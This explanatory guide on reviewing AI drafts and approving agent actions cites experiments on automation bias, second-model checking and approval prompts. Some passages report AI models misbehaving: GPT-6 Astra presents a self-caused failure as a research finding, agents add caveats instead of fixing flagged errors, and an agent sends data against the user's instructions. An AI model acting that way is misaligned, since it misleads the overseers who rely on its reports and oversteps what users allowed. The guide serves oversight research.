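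The *Noland* case shows that text can be checked without anyone reading it. Of the 23 case quotations in the lawyer's opening brief, 21 were invented. The lawyer said that he had written the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it, and run the result through other AI programs to look for errors. He did not read it again before filing, and the court fined him $10,000. Opening the first few cases would have revealed the problem. AI tools may still help a careful reviewer, but in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that teams using AI were no better than unaided teams at assessing whether social science results could be reproduced.

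### The errors of current models

Invented references are a less useful warning sign with the best current models. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, "which makes it harder to describe". This is one experienced user's impression, and many offices use older or cheaper models.

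Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade itself.

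*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such an error from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who recalculated the 22% would have found it correct. To notice that the explanation was wrong, the reviewer would have had to open some of the failed runs or ask what else could have stopped them.

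The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. But even when given many examples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 produced a graph too cluttered to make its point, while a designer produced a simple one. So reviewers should probably spend less time on the well-specified parts of a draft and more on its emphasis, explanations and choice of what to include.

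Sending comments back to the model doesn't guarantee a correction. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two long runs in which agents reviewed their own work and identified many of the problems that experts later raised, but mostly added caveats to their existing findings instead of fixing them. If the manager objects to the 12% figure and the next draft says that "delivery performance may vary by year", the objection hasn't been resolved. The reviewer should check whether the figure or the conclusion changed.

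### When the draft is right and the reviewer is wrong

As models improve, more of a reviewer's objections will be mistaken. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right. The graders first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found. Two questions also left a convention unspecified, so the researchers changed the answer key to accept more than one result.

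Suppose an AI system gets 98% of calculations right and the person checking it gets 95% right. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that they never give the same wrong answer. Only the person is wrong in 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of cases, only the system is wrong in 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%, and both are wrong in 0.1%. They therefore disagree in 6.9% of cases, and the system is right in 71% of those.

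Reviewers still shouldn't defer to the AI, because the remaining disagreements include every error they could catch. But a disagreement only shows them where to look. Before changing a figure, they should find evidence for the replacement and check that both sides were answering the same question. Physics problems with a single answer are an easy case, but a manager and an AI system that disagree about a supplier's reliability may just be using different definitions of "late".

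### How much effort reviewers make

Following all six steps takes work, and people say they do less of it when they trust the AI. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Workers' reasons for not checking included time pressure, a belief that checking was not part of their job, and difficulty improving the AI's answer in an unfamiliar subject. Many said their effort had moved from producing material to verifying it and fitting it to their needs.

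The survey relies on people's own accounts of their thinking. Someone who never noticed a problem cannot report failing to think about it, and the researchers had just shown participants examples of critical thinking, which may have influenced what they recalled. The survey also can't show whether confidence in AI reduces checking, because workers may trust AI most on easy, routine tasks, where less checking is sensible. Lee and colleagues note that judging people by their output is also a problem, because someone who uses an AI answer unedited may have thought carefully about it first.

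In *Bias in the Loop*, an annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants saw a suggested value, supposedly from AI, and said whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

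People who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not have to. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66%), and a fuller analysis found no clear difference. Having to write the correction may discourage both careless and valid objections, so an organisation could let reviewers flag a doubtful claim without correcting it immediately.

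The kind of error made a much larger difference than the extra work did.

| Error in the suggested value | Share of cases in which people caught it |
|---|---|
| Spelling error, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

People could find the first two kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. To find the third, they had to check the figure against a definition, such as whether it covered the whole company. Most missed it, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The equivalent in the packaging briefing would be a delivery count that matches the records but leaves out deliveries the supplier rescheduled.

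A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, although it may have been too small to matter. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start didn't help either, whereas one early failure seemed to make Manzey's students more careful for two hours. Beck's participants had less training than Manzey's students and much less time with the system. Participants with a more favourable view of AI caught fewer errors, but the sceptics also rejected more correct values, and fewer than half the participants had answered the questions about their views. Since everyone saw suggestions, the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without them.

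An AI label can also change how professionals respond to a mistake that is in plain view. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or an AI system, and measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

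| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Goulas and colleagues report that when the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 22% larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

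The gaps were large under either label. A teacher who accepted the suggested mark of 5 would have been 3 points off. The average gap was 1.4 to 1.9 points, about half to two thirds of that error, even though the correct answers were listed on the page. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so it isn't clear how much of the gap the suggestion caused. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for marking generously or strictly.

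The researchers attribute this to teachers seeing a strict AI system as competent, but their evidence is hard to follow. They report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, but also that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability when the mark was harsh. They asked about ability after the marking, so teachers may have adjusted their opinion of the source to fit what they had done. The result is still a useful warning that people reviewing AI criticism of a person or a supplier can mistake severity for rigour.

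### Deciding what to check

People weigh the effort of a correction against its benefit. In *OmniScribble* (2026), a study of eight people animating sketches with AI, participants often accepted imperfect results if they were good enough, and five of the eight intervened at least once during their AI-assisted tasks. Some expected a later stage to smooth out small flaws. Leaving flaws for later may work for an animation, but it is a bad habit in a report if the next reader assumes someone has already checked it.

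A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. A check is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, plus the cost *c*. The difference between the two gives the rule.

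Suppose 3% of claims are wrong, and checking a claim takes $5 of someone's time and catches 80% of errors. If an error would cost $500, the check saves an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × $500 = $12, so it is worth doing. If an error would cost $100, the check saves only $2.40 and isn't worth doing. The check breaks even when an error would cost about $208. Almost any error in the packaging briefing would cost more than that if it affected a contract worth €500,000 a year, but an error about the supplier's history might cost less.

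The rule leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they change something correct. Let *f* be the false rejection rate and *K* the cost of each wrong change. The check then has to satisfy

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

If the false rejection rate is 10% and each wrong change costs $100, the right-hand side is $5 + $9.70 = $14.70, so even checking the $500 claim is no longer worth the cost. This is another reason to ask for evidence before changing a draft.

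The chance of finding an error also depends on the error and the reviewer's effort. If a check catches only 31% of errors, as with the rule-based mistakes in Beck's experiment, it saves $4.65 on the $500 claim and fails the test. In that case, it makes sense to use a better check, such as asking someone who knows the definitions. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. A reviewer's usual catch rate may therefore overstate their chance of catching the errors that an AI system states most confidently.

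Errors also tend to cluster in certain drafts, which an average error rate hides. Suppose one draft in ten is bad, with 21% of its claims wrong, while the other nine have 1% wrong. The average is still 3%. If the first claim a reviewer checks is wrong, the chance that this is a bad draft rises from 10% to 70%, and the chance that the next claim is wrong rises to 15%. Checking a $100 claim now saves $12 on average, which makes the check worthwhile. A reviewer short of time could therefore check a few claims from different parts of the draft, then check the rest if any are wrong. Deloitte's client could have done this with a handful of references.

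The loss from an error is the hardest number to estimate, and the person doing the check often doesn't bear it. A consultant's invented reference may embarrass the client, and a wrong statement in a benefits letter may cost a claimant a month's income. The calculation needs to include those losses and count every use of the text. An error that costs $100 in one letter costs $100,000 in a template used for a thousand letters, and the same $5 check then saves an average of $2,400.

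Averages are also a poor guide when a single error could ruin a company or injure someone, because there may be no later gains to make up for it. Some checks are compulsory regardless of how the calculation comes out. A lawyer in California has to read every cited case, even when an error in the citation would probably do no harm.

The rule applies to one claim at a time, so it gives no value to looking for what the draft leaves out. The reviewer has to set aside separate time for that, based on how much depends on the decision. For the packaging contract, half an hour reading the supplier's file might be reasonable even after every sentence in the two-page briefing has passed the check.

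## Ways to reduce over-reliance during checking

A reviewer can follow a good procedure and still accept a wrong claim because they saw the AI's answer first and it sounded right. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing what reviewers do before they see an answer, what they practise on and what help they get. A good remedy helps reviewers catch more wrong claims without making them reject many more correct ones.

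### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they see or accept AI output, such as recording their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

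Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested steps designed to make people think more carefully about an AI's recommendations when making decisions. These steps reduced over-reliance significantly more than explaining the recommendations did, but people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. The steps also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so making them compulsory may be least effective for the reviewers who particularly need help.

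Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing steps on longer work by giving 214 people writing tasks based on long documents, such as a collection of product reviews. For each task, an AI system produced a step-by-step plan and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

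The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to the mental effort of the task. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, though, so an organisation that picks a forcing step by asking reviewers which they prefer could pick a less effective one. Doing both exercises seemed to bring no extra benefit and may have been worse than doing one.

In the packaging briefing, the AI system's plan might include comparing the current price with a rival's quote. That comparison assumes that both prices cover the same volume and include delivery. A reviewer who writes down these assumptions before opening the draft knows what to look for.

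Recording an answer doesn't stop people from abandoning it. In the farming trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing steps may even make automation bias worse in some settings. It cites a study by Ashktorab and colleagues that tested steps such as reading the source first, highlighting it and formulating an answer. A reviewer who records an answer therefore also needs a rule for handling disagreements, such as changing the answer only when a source supports the change.

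An AI assistant can also prompt people to think by asking questions instead of giving an answer. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and US in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no AI, and another could click for AI advice. A third had to consult an assistant that gave direct answers, and a fourth had to consult one that only encouraged reflection.

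In one scenario, people imagined being a taxi driver who had taken the route where fewer drivers were late (11%, compared with 15%) and then learned how the trip went. Without AI, a bad trip raised the share who would switch to the other route by 32 percentage points. With direct answers, the rise was 10 points, significantly less than with the reflective assistant. In another scenario, having already paid for a worse meeting room made people more likely to keep it. Direct answers reduced this effect from 29 points to 16, while the reflective assistant did not change it significantly.

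Direct answers did harm in a scenario about magazine subscriptions that included a decoy, an inferior option that makes another option look better. The decoy influenced people who received direct answers but not people without AI. When BIT tried out the assistant, they found that it could explain how the decoy pushed people towards the other option and then recommend that option as the most logical choice.

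The experiment measured common errors in human reasoning, not acceptance of AI errors. In most scenarios the AI's advice was good, so withholding it removed useful help. The subscription scenario, in which the direct answer misled people, is the closest to the problem a reviewer faces. The comparisons are also uncertain because 35% of those assigned the reflective assistant dropped out, compared with 6% of those without AI. People who finished with either compulsory assistant took nearly ten minutes, while those without AI took six. When BIT then removed the AI and set two similar problems, it found no significant differences between the groups, so the prompts to reflect had not created a habit.

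A forcing step done by hand also takes time, as it did when Qin's participants wrote down their own ideas first, so it would be hard to justify for each of a hundred claims in a report.

### Practising on known failures

Telling reviewers that AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort, but people in many of these experiments had heard that warning and still followed wrong advice. Training can go further by letting reviewers see the system fail.

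For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students on an earlier version of the life-support simulation used in Manzey's later experiments. A diagnostic aid raised an alarm for each fault it detected, then gave a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. For the others, the aid worked perfectly.

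All 23 students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It missed two faults during this time and gave a wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training were much better at noticing the first fault it missed in the test. The other students had nearly caught up by the second, probably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. But seeing the aid miss faults did not visibly protect students from its wrong diagnosis. Both groups had looked at only about 60% of the readings needed to verify its earlier diagnoses.

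An earlier experiment by the same group found the reverse. Students who saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. Both experiments were small, so they could have missed modest effects. Together they suggest that people become careful about the kind of failure they have seen, not about the system as a whole.

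Reviewers who practise only on drafts with false statements may therefore learn little about finding omissions. Practice material for the packaging contract could include one draft that gives the wrong notice period and another that leaves out a lawsuit against the supplier.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". The training greatly reduced one kind of error the first time it could occur, but most students still followed a wrong diagnosis.

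People can learn from a failure only if they find out about it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor and answered those again. The researchers had secretly told the AI which answer to argue for, to give it a good or bad record over the first four discussions.

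In one experiment with 420 students, each student's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who discussed that question with the AI switched to the wrong answer.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
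| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied far less on an AI that had kept making mistakes. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it, and nearly half of them gave up a correct answer to follow the advice of an AI that had been wrong every time.

In the first four discussions, when the AI disagreed with students who received no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. They resisted many of its false arguments, yet were no more sceptical of it afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. Similar uncertainty may explain why Beck's participants did no better after three wrong suggestions at the start.

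Feedback helped less when people were unsure. In an experiment with 123 students, participants had little confidence about the final question. Even with feedback, 61% of those whose AI had been wrong four times adopted its answer to that question. Trust in the AI also started high. In another experiment, adults recruited online who disagreed with the AI in their first discussion adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human advisor. A new tool therefore needs the closest checks at the start, before anyone has seen it fail.

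These experiments may exaggerate the problem. The AI argued for wrong answers by design, the participants earned nothing for being right, and each had only five short discussions. At work, people use the same tool for months and sometimes find out how its advice turned out. But feedback is often late or ambiguous. If the packaging supplier performs badly next year, the manager may never learn whether the briefing was wrong or the supplier was unlucky.

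Practice with failures can also raise the false rejection rate. In the experiment with 123 students, the AI was right on about half the final questions, and its persuasiveness did not differ significantly between when it was right (76%) and when it was wrong (82%). The students had learned how far to trust the AI in general, but not how to tell its good arguments from its bad ones. If nearly every practice draft contains a serious error, reviewers may start rejecting good work. Many of the practice drafts should probably be correct, and the feedback should cover wrong rejections as well as missed errors.

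### Explanations and evidence

Many AI systems give reasons for their answers, but findings appear to conflict on whether these explanations help reviewers. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check.

Both can be true, because an explanation may give a reader a reason to agree, a way to check, or both. In the experiment with 420 students, the AI's arguments made a wrong answer much more convincing. About half the students received only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer, instead of a discussion with the AI. On the final question, where the AI was always wrong, 17% of these students were persuaded, compared with 42% of those who had the discussion.

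The earlier questions show the benefit. The table shows how often students without feedback adopted the AI's answer when they had initially disagreed with it.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-line message | 25% | 32% |
| Discussion | 81% | 48% |

Unlike the message, the discussion gave students a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, though it also led more of them to accept wrong answers. People in a discussion can ask questions and press for details, which they can't do with a written explanation. The researchers had also chosen questions that the students felt sure about. Across all four experiments, true and false arguments persuaded people about equally when they had little confidence in their own answer.

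This suggests that explanations help people who can check them against something, such as their knowledge of the subject or the records. In these experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated their own knowledge of the subject highly were not.

A well-argued explanation is also weak evidence that the answer is right. *Who Does What?* reports an experiment in which language models gave explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in the same or similar words. The reviewer of the packaging briefing could ask for the case against renewing and get an equally fluent explanation.

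An explanation is safer when it leads the reviewer to evidence outside the AI's answer. If the AI says a supplier has become more reliable since its warehouse move, that statement gives the reviewer a reason to agree, but a link to the monthly delivery records lets them quickly find out whether it is true. Under the earlier rule for deciding what to check, the link helps because it makes a check take less effort, whereas a persuasive argument may make the reviewer less likely to find the error.

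AI can supply evidence without a conclusion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. For the notice period, the AI system could show the clause in the contract and every later amendment, and leave the reviewer to work out the date. This takes more effort than reading an answer. The reviewer still depends on the AI to find the amendments, so this approach doesn't replace a separate search of the folder.

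### AI help for the reviewer

AI can also help people judge the answer itself. Shi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in one of the largest experiments on the subject, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a household robot's plan was safe, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, and whether statements about a culture were true. For each question, three people answered without help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with the other, giving 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. The researchers used each group's most common answer as its final answer.

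They compared these answers with those of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are well behind today's best. The researchers had also looked for tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, so there would be errors to correct. The results therefore apply to work the AI often gets wrong.

The researchers define two quantities:

opportunity = the share of questions on which people are right and the AI is wrong

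risk = the share of questions on which people are wrong and the AI is right

Without help, people answered 62.5% of questions correctly, and Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Letting people overrule Sonnet could raise an organisation's accuracy by up to 12.7 percentage points (the opportunity) or lower it by up to 15.5 (the risk). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of questions (65.3% + 12.7%).

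One kind of help showed raters Sonnet's three best answers, each with a short reason. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from just taking the top answer. In the other kind, Gemini divided the question into subtasks and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to the rater. The table shows how accuracy changed with help. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

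| | Three answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |

Although overall accuracy barely changed, the help made people better at the questions the model could answer alone and much worse at those where it needed correcting. With Sonnet's three answers, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so even someone who always knew whom to believe could have reached only about 72% accuracy, down from 78%.

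The middle row is only roughly a catch rate, because unaided raters answered the questions themselves rather than reviewing an AI's answer. The researchers also used a model's separate answers to the same questions to judge whether it was wrong, and those answers could differ from what it showed the raters.

Showing raters alternative answers did not solve the problem of over-reliance. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of the three was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11% of the time in the deception task and 16% of the time in a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred.

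The subtask method failed for a different reason. It was designed to give people the uncertain parts of a task, but it mostly gave them AI answers to review. Gemini answered each subtask several times, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched. If confidence was high, the rater saw the answer already filled in and could edit it; if it was low, the subtask was left blank. On the questions about cultures, the system filled in 96% of subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank.

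Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a poor test of whether they are right, because the model can make the same mistake every time. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that unaided people got right.

One question shows how the subtasks could steer people. Raters judged which of two replies had been preferred by a user who was worried about writing for streaming services. All three unaided raters chose the reply that engaged with the user's specific point, as the user had. In Gemini's subtasks, raters judged which reply gave more empathetic and detailed validation, and which was better overall, with the other reply already filled in. All three assisted raters chose the filled-in reply. They took 57 to 347 seconds, while the unaided raters took 27 to 80. The subtasks looked like careful reasoning but mostly repeated the model's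 preference in smaller pieces. The raters had not seen the whole conversation, so the unaided group may have been partly lucky.

Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, where unaided people did badly. But Sonnet's three answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that required searching, probably in part because the assistant couldn't search the web. On detailed plans that would have been unsafe for the robot to carry out, unaided people were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for those with help. Help raised accuracy on safe plans, but for an organisation worried about accidents, that doesn't make up for missing more of the unsafe ones.

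The comparisons between help and no help are observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people to conditions at random, so different kinds of people may have taken part. Each kind of help also used only one model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. But a group of generally weaker raters should have done worse whether the model was right or wrong. The groups with help did worse when the model was wrong and better when it was right, which is what over-reliance would produce.

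The researchers also tried combining people's answers with the AI's automatically. They tested 260 setups, which varied the dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers, with several rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each setup, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than using only the people's answers or only the AI's, whichever were better. The models' confidence was often a poor guide to where people would do better, so an organisation can't safely send reviewers only the answers that an AI system marks as uncertain.

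### A second model as checker

A second model can check a draft in minutes and doesn't get tired. How much it adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If *a* and *b* are the shares of questions that two checkers get wrong, and *j* is the share that both get wrong, the correlation between their errors is

φ = (*j* − *a* × *b*) / √(*a* × (1 − *a*) × *b* × (1 − *b*))

On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues reserved for testing, Sonnet was wrong on 33.0%, Gemini on 35.1% and both on 25.1%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 11.6% (0.330 × 0.351). The correlation between their errors was 0.60, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. The correlation between people's errors and either model's was about 0.41.

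The table, calculated from the published accuracies, shows what this means for someone checking Sonnet's answers. The last column assumes every question has only two possible answers. Sonnet alone was right 67% of the time.

| Second opinion | Correlation with Sonnet's errors | Share of Sonnet's errors it got right | Chance that Sonnet is right when both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.60 | 24% | 69% |
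| Three unaided people, by vote | 0.41 | 37% | 72% |
| A hypothetical checker as accurate as Gemini, with unrelated errors | 0 | 65% | 79% |

When the two models agree, the chance that Sonnet is right rises only from 67% to 69%. Disagreement is more useful because it exposes up to a quarter of Sonnet's errors with almost no human effort, though someone still has to find out which model is right. When questions have more than two possible answers, the models may also give different wrong answers, so their disagreement could reveal more errors than the table suggests.

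Unaided people were slightly less accurate than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they correctly answered more of the questions that Sonnet got wrong than Gemini did. That advantage disappeared once people had seen Sonnet's suggestions. Across all the questions, they then correctly answered 20.6% of those Sonnet got wrong, which is no better than Gemini alone. If an organisation wants a human opinion that differs from the AI's, it has to collect that opinion before showing anyone the AI's answer.

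Asking a model to criticise a draft has a similar limit. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which an AI critic improved individuals' performance, but people working with the critic did no better than the model alone.

These correlations come from two models and a set of difficult tasks, so other pairs may overlap more or less. Models can also make the same error because they read the same document. If both read the expired version of the packaging contract, they will agree on the wrong notice period. It helps to give the second model the full folder and ask it the original questions before it sees the draft. The reviewer can then compare the two sets of answers and check each difference against the records.

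### Choosing a remedy for the draft

No experiment has compared all these remedies on the same drafts. The suggestions below follow from how each one worked and what it cost.

| Kind of draft | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation that rests on a few judgement calls | Reviewers record their own answer and list the plan's assumptions before reading | Some time for each decision |
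| A long report with many facts to check | AI finds the relevant passages without giving a verdict, and a second model looks for disagreements | Time to read the evidence and resolve the differences |
| A steady flow of similar drafts | Practice on drafts with known errors and omissions, with prompt feedback | Preparing the material, and possibly more wrong rejections |
| A draft on a subject the reviewer doesn't know | Someone who knows the subject reviews it | Finding that person |
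| A text in which errors would do little harm | A second model, or no extra check | A few missed errors |

Over-reliance is hardest to reduce when reviewers don't know the subject, because most of the other remedies depend on some knowledge of it. These reviewers have little to write down before seeing the AI's answer, and they can't easily tell a good explanation from a bad one. More AI help may only make them more confident in the AI's answer. If no expert is available, they can still check the facts against the sources, but they should tell whoever makes the decision that nobody has checked the reasoning.

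The packaging briefing is mainly a recommendation based on judgement, but a few of its facts matter a great deal. Before opening the draft, the reviewer could spend ten minutes writing down whether the supplier seems reliable enough to keep, and what would change that view. Meanwhile, a second model could answer the main factual questions from the original files. The reviewer would then read the draft, look up every point where the two models differ, and check the notice period and delivery figures in the records even if the models agree on them.

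The AI system can write the reviewer's checklist and attach the relevant pages, but it should leave the answers blank. If it fills them in, the reviewer is in the same position as the raters who received 96% of their subtasks already answered.

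## Approving actions by AI agents

If a reviewer misses a mistake in the packaging briefing, someone may still correct it before anyone acts. When an AI agent can email the supplier, pay an invoice or deploy new code, the reviewer's approval starts the action, so any mistake takes effect at once. In the four-stage model, approval is the last point before action implementation.

The reviewer also sees less than with a finished text, perhaps only a one-line request to send a spreadsheet to the rival supplier. Suppose the manager told the agent to share only total volumes, but the agent built the spreadsheet from invoices that show what the company pays now. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can find the problem only by checking the file's history.

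### What the request shows

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this history people need. They assigned 80 volunteers evenly to four kinds of approval request. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What people saw | Approved bad requests | Approved good requests | Median time |
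|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The linked version also stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests with the linked version than with the plain log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

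Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt hadn't made clear how approving the action would affect the files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

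### Four forms of approval

| Form | What the reviewer sees | Main cost | How it becomes routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A careful reading before work starts | People approve any sensible-looking outline |
| Approving each step | One pending action | Constant interruptions | Similar requests teach people to click |
| Reviewing a log | What the agent has already done | Reading time, and some harm may be permanent | People look only at the final result |
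| A time window for veto | A planned action and a deadline | Delay, and someone has to be available | Nobody responds, and the action goes ahead |

Plan approval focuses the person on the overall approach. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that the company added it to Claude Code because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. xAI's *Plan mode* recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, but not for obvious fixes. A plan can still leave out an important detail. "Notify the supplier" could mean sending a letter that asks about a discount or one that ends the contract, so the manager approving the plan also needs to see the letter.

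Approving each step gives the most control, but the interruptions can cancel out the benefit of using an agent. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The paper also cites a study of 48 people, who preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since an early error can spoil everything built on it. A few well-placed checkpoints may therefore work better than approving every step or only the final result.

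A log suits actions that someone can undo. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% said they checked the result once the agent had finished. But a log of every action is long, and 42.1% said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

With a veto window, the agent acts at a set time unless someone objects. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people with a veto spent longer checking, perhaps because the aid gave them a fixed interval to do it. But in an office, the manager may spend the whole interval in a meeting, and the record will look the same as if they had read the request and agreed. A veto window is therefore a poor choice for a letter giving notice to a supplier, which the agent should send only if the manager approves it.

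### How often people say yes

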